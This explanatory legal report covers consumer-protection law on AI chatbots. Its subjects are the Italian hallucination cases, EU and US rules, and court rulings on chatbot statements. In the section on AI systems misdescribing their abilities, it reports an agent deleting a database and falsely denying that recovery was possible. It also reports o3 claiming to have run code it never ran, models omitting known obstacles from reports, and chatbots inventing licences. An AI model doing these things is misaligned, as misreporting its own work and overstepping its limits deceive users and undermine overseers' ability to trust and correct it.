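Real people are less careful than this, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how much that matters. An Italian bank, Compass Banca, had offered borrowers a personal loan and, at the same time, optional insurance against unrelated risks. The AGCM thought the presentation made the two look like a single package, an example of framing, where the way an offer is presented changes what people choose. It fined the bank €4.7 million in 2019. The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is perfectly rational.

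The Court answered that cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement, can affect the average consumer too. But the mere risk of a bias does not make a practice unfair. An authority must establish that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a very cautious change with a rather high threshold, and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. Offering a loan and unrelated insurance together, as the bank did, is not always unfair, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling.

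People may trust a chatbot's answer because it is fluent and confident. After *Compass Banca*, Firm B can't simply reply that a rational customer would have ignored the style. The authority would still want evidence about this chatbot, since it can't rely on a general psychology textbook. An experiment could show, for example, that customers accepted more wrong answers when the chatbot sounded certain.

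Two older rulings that Hinrichs and De Hert discuss may be more useful against AI companies. In *Teekanne*, a food case, the Court accepted that a correct list of ingredients may not undo a false impression created by the pictures on a packet. In *Canal Digital Danmark*, it held that a company can mislead people by overemphasising part of the information, even if it also provides the rest. An advert that says "98% accurate" in large type, with a footnote explaining that the test questions were simple, could be misleading for the same reason.

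### The Italian chatbot cases

The AGCM opened its three investigations between April and June 2025. It alleged that each company had failed to warn users clearly that its chatbot could produce false or invented answers.

| Service | Warning about errors at the time | Main promises | Case closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated, for reference only", in English | Permanent Italian notice, extra notices on sensitive topics, work to reduce errors | 16 December 2025 |
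| Le Chat (Mistral) | None in the chat window, but one in the help centre | Permanent Italian notice, clearer terms, a translated website | 17 February 2026 |
| Nova AI | None | Permanent Italian notice, clearer description of its models and plans | 21 April 2026 |

DeepSeek's free chatbot, run by two Chinese companies, had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. Its short notice appeared in English even when people wrote in Italian. The terms of use were more explicit, stating that answers "may contain errors or omissions" and making users alone responsible for relying on them. But the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. In charges quoted in the communications regulator AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), the AGCM described the short notice as too generic to tell the average consumer about hallucinations.

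The company offered a package of changes, which DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) sets out in detail:

- a permanent notice in Italian below the box where users type, telling them always to check answers because they may be inaccurate
- a further notice at the end of answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance
- terms of use in Italian, with links from the sign-up page and the permanent notice
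- training in Italian consumer law for the relevant staff
- technical work to reduce hallucinations

On the technical side, DeepSeek promised to filter unreliable text out of its training data and to train the model on questions and answers chosen to reduce hallucinations. It also described a system that penalises invented answers during training, and a web search that favours authoritative sources. The AGCM welcomed these measures as more than the charge required. But the document describes several of them, including the web search, as already in place, and it sets no target for the error rate. As PPC Land (2026) points out, DeepSeek has to report that it has carried out the measures, but doesn't have to show that errors fell.

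The French company Mistral clearly warned in its help centre that Le Chat could occasionally give incorrect answers, and recommended checking them. However, according to the charges in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025), users on a computer had to go through four screens to reach the warning, which seemed to be available only in English and French.

Mistral AI denied any breach in its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*. It said that new users had to accept its terms in a pop-up window, and that the chatbot normally advised people to consult a professional on health, legal or tax questions. It also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply at the time because it had not yet offered Le Chat in Italy, although people there could reach it. Mistral dated that offer to 29 May 2025, when it began a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad.

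Mistral still agreed to display "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers" in Italian below the chat box, with a shorter version in its phone app. It added warnings to its terms and linked to them from the sign-up and login pages and the app stores. Unlike DeepSeek, it did not promise to reduce errors.

DeepSeek shows its notice in Italian when the user writes in Italian, while Mistral uses the language of the browser or app. Mistral wanted to avoid processing extra data and to keep the screen from constantly changing for people who switch languages. As a result, someone who writes in Italian but has their browser set to English will get Mistral's warning in English.

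**Nova AI.** ScaleUp, a Turkish company, sells access to other companies' models through an app called Nova AI. The AGCM found no warning about hallucinations in the chat window, the app store or the terms. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) records that the AGCM also objected to how the product was described. Nova's website called it a "revolutionary AI chatbot" built on GPT-4o and Gemini, while other pages also mentioned Claude and DeepSeek. In the free web version, only GPT-4o mini worked. Users who chose another model were offered a subscription, but weren't told which versions they would get.

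A customer could easily have paid for models that the developers also offered for free. ScaleUp agreed to show what each plan includes before people pay. It will also explain that Nova is a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers (AGCM press release, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026)). This part of the case is the closest to an ordinary capability claim, because the description could have led buyers to expect a better product than the underlying models.

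### Why a free chatbot involves a commercial decision

The directive protects people when they make a "transactional decision", which the Italian code calls a commercial decision. The definition covers decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product. Because DeepSeek charged Italian users nothing, it is not obvious that they had such a decision to make.

The AGCM considered choosing one chatbot over its competitors to be a commercial decision. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025), by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that in the Nova case the AGCM added that this holds even if the user pays no money, citing several Italian court decisions. The Court of Justice also reads the term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it included a shopper's decision to enter a shop, which also costs nothing. Without a broad reading of this kind, consumer law would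 not cover what a company says about a free chatbot until the company asked users to subscribe.

The AGCM also argued that users who trusted the answers might later make bad decisions, for example about their health or money. This harm is more serious, but it fits the definition less well. Someone who files a wrong tax return because she trusted a chatbot has made a decision about her taxes, not about the chatbot. An authority has a stronger case if it focuses on her earlier choice to use the chatbot for a tax question.

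### Two defences

DeepSeek argued that hallucinations are an objective problem that no AI company has managed to eliminate, and that it was already taking reasonable steps to reduce them. AGCM (2025) accepted that current technology cannot remove them entirely. But DeepSeek was accused of not telling users about hallucinations clearly enough, which it could have done however its model worked. Its defence also shows that it knew about the problem. When a company can't remove a risk, its customers have to manage it themselves, and they can only do so if they know about it.

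The argument that the law can't demand the impossible would work better if an authority instead accused DeepSeek of lacking professional diligence merely because its chatbot sometimes invented facts. The company would still have to show that it had used available methods, such as checking answers against reliable sources.

The defence also exposes a weakness in the AGCM's reasoning. The AGCM alleged that users needed the information to decide whether to choose DeepSeek over its competitors. But if every chatbot hallucinates, learning that DeepSeek does gives users no reason to prefer another one. The new notices don't help them choose either, since all three services now carry almost the same warning. Users could compare the services if they knew how often each chatbot was wrong on medical or legal questions, but none of the companies had to disclose that.

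Mistral's argument that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes is harder to answer. A company doesn't mislead people by leaving out something they already know, and the average consumer is reasonably well-informed. A court might well accept that consumers know chatbots can be wrong, and more readily each year. It should be less willing to accept that they know about particular weaknesses. A self-employed person may know that AI makes mistakes but not that a tax chatbot gets about two in three of her questions wrong. If general warnings become unnecessary because everyone knows chatbots are fallible, authorities will have to ask for more specific ones.

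### What the closed cases leave undecided

All three cases ended without a finding of infringement. Italian law allows the AGCM to close a case this way if the company offers commitments that remove the possible unfairness and the AGCM makes them binding. If the company breaks them, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and reopen the case.

The cases therefore closed without a ruling on whether the earlier notices were unlawful, and closing them did not clear the companies. They also left open whether "for reference only" would have been enough in Italian, whether common knowledge can excuse silence, and whether a warning several clicks away counts. AGCM (2026) recorded Mistral's argument about the date of its Italian launch but did not rule on it.

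Since a 2019 amendment, the directive has required EU countries to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation. An Italian who lost money by relying on an invented answer from DeepSeek could try to use that right, but she would have no decision to cite and would have to prove for herself that the old notice was unfair.

The commitments bind only the companies that made them, but GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, expects other AI companies to learn from the DeepSeek decision what the AGCM considers effective, including a permanent notice in the user's language. Copying the notice would cost little. However, such notices may not change what people do, and the AGCM accepted them without citing any test on users.

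### A dispute between two regulators

When a practice spreads over the internet, Italian law requires the AGCM to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion. In all three cases, AGCOM declined. It argued that the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines, gave it jurisdiction over the matter. It considered the chatbots AI search engines because they gather information from the web and combine it into one answer.

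The AGCM disagreed and tested the idea. It typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and got results about a song of that name by the singer Dalida. DeepSeek and Le Chat replied with friendly greetings. The AGCM also pointed out that chatbots write poems and solve mathematics problems without searching the web, and that users can switch the search function off.

The greeting test doesn't settle much, since a chatbot could be a search engine for some questions and something else for others. The AGCM's better argument was that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in place, so a chatbot could fall under both. The AGCM closed the cases, while AGCOM reserved the right to act on any breaches of the Act. No court resolved the disagreement, so a chatbot company in Italy could still face two regulators over the same missing warning.

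### The directive and the AI Act together

If the directive conflicts with a more specific EU rule on unfair practices, the specific rule takes priority. The AI Act should usually not override the directive in this way, though a chatbot provider might argue that it only has to tell users what the Act requires. In a 2018 ruling that the AGCM relied on, the Court of Justice held that the other rule takes priority only if its duties make it impossible for a company to comply with both. Firm B can easily tell customers both that its chatbot is an AI, as Article 50 requires, and that it is often wrong about self-employment.

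The Italian cases show how far apart the two sets of duties can be. According to BDK Advokati, the AI Act did not itself oblige DeepSeek or ScaleUp to warn users about hallucinations. Firm B could likewise comply with either law and break the other:

| What Firm B tells the bank's customers | AI Act | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI", and "98% accurate" | Probably complies | Very probably misleading |
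| "This is an AI", and nothing about self-employed people | Probably complies | Possibly a misleading omission |
| Honest accuracy figures, but not that it is an AI | Breach | Unfair if customers would otherwise have decided differently |

Breaching the AI Act can help prove a case under consumer law. The preamble to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats mandatory rules for an industry as evidence of what professional diligence requires. If EU law requires certain information in advertising or marketing, that information also automatically counts as material under Article 7 of the directive. It is arguable whether this covers the notice telling people they are interacting with an AI, because that notice applies to conversations in general, not just marketing. The case is stronger for a chatbot that sells things. Article 7 fits the instructions for high-risk systems less well, because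 the provider owes them to the deployer, not consumers.

A company also misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a voluntary code of conduct, breaks a firm and checkable commitment in it, and thereby affects their decisions. Firm A could do this by publicly promoting the fact that it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and then ignoring the code. But few people choose a chatbot because its developer answers other companies' questions within 14 days, so an authority would rarely be able to show that breaking such a commitment affected consumers' decisions.

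### The United Kingdom and the Digital Fairness Act

The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had implemented the directive with equivalent provisions, as Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explained beforehand. The new provisions took effect in April 2025. British courts don't have to follow *Compass Banca*, though they may take it into account. Enforcement changed more, because the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Firm B's "98% accurate" claim would be as risky in the UK as in Italy.

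The EU has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act to protect people from manipulation online. In December 2025, Hinrichs and De Hert hoped it might clarify when exploiting a bias is unfair, but doubted how far the European Commission would go now that it is loosening digital rules. Clarifying this could matter for a chatbot designed to sound more certain than it should. The act is not yet in force, so the 2005 directive still governs claims about an AI system's accuracy and silence about its errors.

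## When an AI system misdescribes its own abilities

A company can't read a chatbot's answers in advance, as it can an advertisement, because the software writes each one after a customer asks. Some answers describe the product itself, such as the tax chatbot's false claim that it checks current law. Legislators wrote most consumer law with advertisements and salespeople in mind, and courts have only begun to decide how it applies to such answers.

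### Abilities, licences, work and obstacles

On 18 May 2026, someone in the Chinese city of Zhenjiang asked an AI app to book a table at a restaurant. The app confirmed the booking, repeated the time and number of guests, and told the customer to mention the reservation on arrival. The restaurant took no bookings through AI apps, and the app had claimed an ability it lacked. The *Legal Daily* reporter 张 (2026) writes in *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* that the app's own support staff said it had no way to pass information to a restaurant.

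AI systems sometimes deny abilities they have. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his database and then told him he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway, and the restore worked.

A chatbot's false claim to be a licensed professional can do harm even if its advice is good. In April 2025, the news site 404 Media reported on therapy chatbots that people had built with Meta's AI Studio. When the reporter asked about their qualifications, some claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. A person might tell a licensed therapist things she would not type into an app, because a therapist has a duty of confidentiality and can lose the licence for breaking it.

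AI systems also report work they have not done. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model without giving it a tool for running code. The model still often said it had run code, in one case on a MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave a number that was not prime and said it had tested it with a program. When challenged, it attributed the error to a copying mistake. Newer models have since replaced o3, but the study gave developers a clear description of the problem.

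Leaving something out of a report can mislead people as much as inventing something. Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to add up a client's invoices for the year, and the file for March is missing. If the agent gives a total without mentioning March, every word of its report may be true, but the accountant will probably file a wrong return. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that in two tests its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

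### How often systems get it wrong

The GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model's reports can therefore become less complete even as it improves in other ways. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles", meaning obstacles they had noticed. A model that never noticed the missing file could not have reported it. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

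Press coverage reduced this finding to a single alarming ratio. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a New Stack headline that the model is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline omits what the model is being compared with. A buyer would also need the actual rates. An increase from 1% to 2% would make little difference to most users, but one from 20% to 40% would make the agent's reports nearly useless without a check.

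In 2025, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts to measure how often its models would invent answers. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI put the rate of deceptive responses at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Both rates fell sharply from o3 to GPT-5, but they also depend heavily on the situation. A company that quoted only the 2.1% figure would mislead a customer whose files often fail to load.

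Predicting success is a different skill from reporting on finished work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve programming tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher estimates for tasks they went on to solve than for tasks they failed, so the estimates were still of some use for choosing between tasks. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, although newer Claude models were. On longer tasks, several models became more overconfident as they worked.

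Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after each task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterward, even though the agent could then examine its finished work. Agents gave the most realistic estimates when told to look for bugs.

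Both studies used programming tasks, because a computer can check the results. They also asked for a percentage, which few customers do. The tax chatbot might be better or worse at judging its own answers, and Firm B could find out by having its test also ask the chatbot how likely each answer is to be correct.

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the company describes training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. After its answer, the model writes a separate "confession", which the developers reward only for honesty. An admission therefore doesn't lower the score for the answer. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests for hallucination:

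| | Admitted a hallucination | Admitted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1), but about 22% of its admissions were false alarms (11 out of 50.2). A bank might accept that many false alarms if each one only sent a customer to a human adviser. But models don't confess to errors they haven't detected, so the method would not help with a wrong tax answer that the model treats as correct.

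### How training produces false self-descriptions

A model can make these statements without anyone at the developer intending it. Language models first learn from text that people wrote, and a person who writes "I've checked the figures" has usually checked them. The model learns that such a phrase belongs at the end of a careful answer, so it may write the phrase without having checked anything. Similarly, a model that has learned from therapists' writing and is told to act as a therapist may claim to have a licence.

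The way developers score models adds to the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so a model that always guesses will score higher on average than one that admits uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more confident than some threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. The same scoring would work for questions a model has to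 answer about itself, such as whether it can book a table.

Later training often rewards answers that a grader prefers. Suppose two tax answers are identical except that one ends with "I have checked this against current law". A grader who can't see what the model did will probably prefer that one. Training then makes the sentence more common, whether or not it is true. A report that the whole job is finished will also look better than one that mentions a missing file, unless the grader knows the file is missing.

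Finally, a model may lack the information it needs to describe itself. For example, Firm B may use Firm A's model without connecting the search tool it was trained with, and the model may not know the tool is missing. Transluce suggested a similar explanation for some of o3's fabrications. OpenAI's system dropped the model's hidden reasoning from the conversation after each answer. If the user then asked how the model had reached a number, it had no record to consult, so it made up a plausible-sounding method.

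### Whether the company has made the statement

A German court has rejected the argument that a chatbot's false answer isn't really the company's own, though the causes above explain why a company might feel that way. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known to the public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It replied that they were and offered an appointment. It then credited them with two other specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist training.

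The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of 12 May 2026. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided on the answers. It also said that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on Aesthetify's own texts, which contained no false titles. It claimed that the error couldn't have influenced anyone, because people know that AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles.

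The court upheld the whole claim. It reasoned that a company can act through software, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2021 about a program that generates contracts. Aesthetify had put the chatbot on its website and decided how it would communicate with customers. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", which the court took as proof of control. It did not matter to the court that nobody could explain how the chatbot had arrived at a particular answer.

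The case concerned the qualifications of two people, not those of the chatbot, but the reasoning would also apply to a chatbot saying "I have checked the current tax law". The case is weaker evidence about fault, because being able to stop an error after a complaint doesn't show that the company could have predicted it, and the court didn't need to decide whether the company could have in order to forbid the statements.

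The ruling may be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June. According to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a Hamburg court also held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false public claim that an association received government money. That case was about the association's rights, not consumer protection.

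Lawyers disagree about how far this trend goes. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Hamm ruling and the 2024 Canadian decision against Air Canada may signal that companies will in effect be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for chatbots on their own websites. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, draws the milder conclusion from four cases in China, Germany and the US that courts increasingly expect providers to manage the risk of hallucinations. Under Cai's reading, a firm that tested its chatbot well might escape liability for a rare error.

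DLA Piper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026. The deception test doesn't require intent, so the FTC could argue that a false answer misleads customers whether a person or an AI wrote it. However, the FTC distinguishes hallucinations from output that a company deliberately steers, and it may be reluctant to treat an honest company's occasional hallucination as deception. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars companies in civil lawsuits from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

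### One wrong answer after the sale

Most of a chatbot's statements about itself reach people who already use it, and a given false statement may reach only one of them. Neither fact is a defence in the European Union, because of a court ruling in a dispute over a Hungarian cable television bill.

In April 2010, a subscriber named Szabó asked the company UPC when the period he had paid for ended, so that he could end his contract then. UPC told him 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. Because of the mistake, he had to pay an extra 5,243 forints, and Hungary's consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court cancelled the fine, reasoning that a single clerical error was not a "practice". The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the authority in *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015).

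The Court ruled that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers customer service after a sale as well as advertising before it. Because the directive sets no minimum number of victims, one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading practice. Otherwise, the consumer would have to find other victims, which is very hard. The Court also held that it didn't matter that UPC's error was unintentional, that it cost little, or that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. Frequency, intention and harm could still affect the penalty.

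The Court went against its Advocate General's advice, as Lexgo notes, so the question was not easy. It has not yet applied the ruling to a chatbot, and a national court could argue that the judges had a company's staff in mind. But the Court looked at what the consumer received and how it affected her decision. That approach seems to give little reason to treat an error by software more leniently than an error by a clerk.

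Suppose Firm B's chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and, in one out of every 1,000, falsely says that it has checked the law. It would mislead roughly 50 people a month. Firm B couldn't defend itself by pointing to the other 49,950 conversations, though they might lower the fine.

Even after *UPC*, a wrong tax answer is a misleading practice only if the false information is about the product and likely to affect a decision about it. "I have checked the current law" describes how the service works, and a customer may keep using it for that reason. If the service wrongly says "You can deduct your train fare", the false statement is about tax. The customer has received a bad service and may have a claim in contract, but the directive fits her case less well.

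US law uses similar words with a different emphasis. Section 5 forbids deceptive "acts or practices", so by its wording a single act can be enough. But the FTC may bring a case only if doing so is in the public interest, and in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929) the Supreme Court threw out a case it considered a private quarrel between two shopkeepers. The FTC also must believe a practice is widespread before it can propose a general rule against it. The FTC would therefore be unlikely to pursue Firm B over one false answer. Fifty a month would make a stronger case, especially if the firm had them in its own logs and did nothing.

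### Rules against chatbots that pose as professionals

California already made it a crime for people without a health licence to use certain professional titles. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends such bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the titles in its "advertising or functionality", and "functionality" covers a chatbot's answers. The law also bans terms that suggest a licensed human is giving the advice when it comes from an AI system.

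California's ban on AI systems presenting themselves as licensed health professionals has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that calls itself a licensed psychologist in three replies could commit three. The boards that license doctors, psychologists and other health professionals can seek a court order to stop violations. They know the titles well but may have little experience of testing software, which could make violations hard to detect because a chatbot may claim a licence in one conversation and deny it in the next.

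AB 489 covers only health professions, so Firm B's chatbot could claim to be a certified tax adviser without breaking this law. It also targets the use of titles rather than claims about quality. A chatbot that promises to be "as good as any therapist" may therefore be easier to defend under AB 489 than one that calls itself a therapist, even though the promise is a bolder claim about its abilities. The FTC's order against DoNotPay addresses such promises better because it covers claims to perform like a human professional.

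State attorneys general have relied on their general consumer laws. In August 2025, the Texas Attorney General opened an investigation of Meta's AI Studio and the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that chatbots had posed as licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", using "delusional" for output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including by making a chatbot seem human. They warned that such outputs could break state law and asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safeguards such as independent audits.

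Such a letter isn't binding, and an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law. If a court accepted the attorneys general's broad definition, almost any hallucination could lead to a consumer law case. DLA Piper reports that other US lawsuits treat chatbots' answers as the unauthorised practice of medicine or law. Those claims have an advantage for plaintiffs because they don't depend on whether a particular user believed the chatbot was human.

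### A chatbot's promise to pay

A Chinese court was much more lenient. City News Service reports that in June 2025, a man used an AI app to look up a university for his sibling, and the app gave the wrong location for the main campus. When he objected, it replied that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

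The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that in this case its words did not express the company's intention either. It also treated the app as a service, not a product, so the user had to show that the developer was at fault, and a wrong answer alone did not prove that. 黎 (2026) reports in *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效* that the court required providers to screen strictly for illegal content, tell users prominently about the limits of the service, and use the industry's usual methods to make answers more reliable. The court found that this developer had done enough to meet these duties.

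The court seems right about the promise. No reasonable person would think that a software company had agreed to pay 100,000 yuan if its chatbot was wrong about the location of a campus. But the court faced a different question from the one in Hamm, because the Chinese user wanted compensation for a loss, while the German association wanted a company to stop misleading people. A court could hold that a chatbot's promise creates no contract and still forbid the company to let the chatbot make such promises.

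The chatbot's purpose also matters. A seller that uses an AI assistant to quote prices invites buyers to rely on those quotes. 人民网's *人民直击｜AI客服的承诺，算数吗？* (2026) describes a case in which an AI assistant told a buyer that a car's price of 28,700 yuan included the ownership transfer and registration fees. The salesperson then demanded another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. China's consumer association lists this case among its typical complaints of 2026. The seller sets the price, and the promise was quite believable, so the reasoning from Hangzhou should protect the seller much less.

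### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute propose a broader rule, a legal duty on providers of language models to tell the truth. Their concern is "careless speech", meaning answers that sound confident and helpful but contain errors, leave out important context or hide uncertainty. One such answer may do little damage, but millions could gradually make science, education and public debate less reliable without giving any single user a reason to sue. They found that existing European duties to tell the truth mostly bind the state or particular professions and sectors.

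The main objection is that no firm can guarantee every answer. Even if a chatbot were right 99.99% of the time, ten million answers a day would include 1,000 false ones. Italy's competition authority accepted that current technology can't remove hallucinations, and the Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hold back innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. A firm that faced a lawsuit for each error might withdraw a chatbot that helps most of its users. Letting companies or governments decide what counts as true on disputed subjects is also risky, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call for open, democratic processes.

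The objection is strong against a duty to be right about everything. It is much weaker against a duty to be right about the product, because the company already knows most of the relevant facts:

| Statement by Firm B's chatbot | How Firm B can check it |
|---|---|
| "I am a certified tax adviser" | Software holds no such certificate, so the statement is always false |
| "I can file your return for you" | Look at which tools the firm has connected |
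| "I have checked the current law" | Compare the answer with the log of searches |
| "I have included all your invoices" | Compare the answer with the log of files that failed to open |
| "I am 95% sure" | Test whether about 95% of such answers are correct |

A program that runs after the chatbot could remove most of the false claims by holding back the sentence about current law whenever the log shows no search. It would miss some unusual wordings, and a search doesn't prove that the chatbot understood what it found. The percentage in the last row needs a different standard. Firm B can't promise that any one answer is correct, but it can measure whether the chatbot's stated confidence is about right on average, and stop the chatbot from giving percentages if it isn't.

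The known cases suggest that fixes of this kind take little work. By the end of June 2026, the Chinese app had changed its reply to say that it couldn't book a table directly but could explain how. Aesthetify needed one instruction and one filter.

Aesthetify's filter was crude, though. The website had at some point advertised other doctors there as qualified specialists, and a filter that blocks the word "specialist" would also block a true answer about them. Customers lose accurate information when a company makes its chatbot evasive to be safe. Aesthetify could have avoided this by giving the chatbot an accurate list of its doctors and their titles.

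## Hidden design aims and the limits set by free speech

Aesthetify's customers could not know that a filter was changing the chatbot's answers. Every company that offers a chatbot makes similar hidden choices when it trains a model or writes the model's instructions. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would treat some of these choices as deception. The FTC was mainly worried about political bias, but its reasoning would cover many other hidden aims. Replies to the proposal also raise the question of how far the Constitution lets the government decide what a company must tell its users, which affects every US disclosure rule for AI.

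### The FTC's reasoning

AI companies advertise their systems as tools for solving users' problems. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argues that these companies have thereby promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output possible, given the limits of technology and resources. Users rely on this promise. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) reports the FTC's figure that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. The FTC concludes that a company probably deceives its users if it secretly steers a system toward aims they didn't ask for and wouldn't expect.

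The FTC considers the promise material because people use it to choose a product. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) quotes the agency's concern that a developer's "hidden agenda" could lead people to pay for a service that doesn't behave as advertised, or to rely on worse answers. The main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices".

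A chatbot can still have several aims. The FTC accepts that users may expect it to balance accuracy with brevity and clarity, and that they sometimes ask for fiction. A company could also give its chatbot a political leaning. Tech Policy Press points out that the legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output, so a slanted chatbot is deceptive only if the company has led users to expect something else.

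The proposal doesn't cover hallucinations caused by technical limits, though a company that understates how often they happen may still deceive people. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks don't concern the FTC either.

Disclosing a hidden aim can avert liability. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints the FTC's summary, which asks companies to make clear that they are prioritising aims other than those users requested or would expect. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a line in the terms of service or a single notice that later marketing contradicts may not be enough. More surprising aims require more prominent disclosure.

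The FTC took up this subject because President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, gave it 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since replaced. The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months, then voted 2–0 to ask for comments. The comment period closed on 31 July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding law, since a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law and intends to enforce it.

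### Why users might need to know

Suppose the bank asks Firm B to make the tax chatbot recommend the bank's own pension plan whenever a customer wants to pay less tax. Every answer might be accurate, because pension contributions often reduce tax. But a customer who asks for the best way to lower her bill would get a recommendation chosen to earn the bank fees, and she couldn't detect this by checking the facts. If she knew about the instruction, she could trust the advice less, as people do with a human adviser who works on commission.

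Real systems have served aims that users didn't request. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, list several updates to xAI's chatbot Grok. After one update, Grok repeatedly mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. After another, it praised Elon Musk, who runs xAI, in unrealistic terms. xAI was advertising Grok at the time as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

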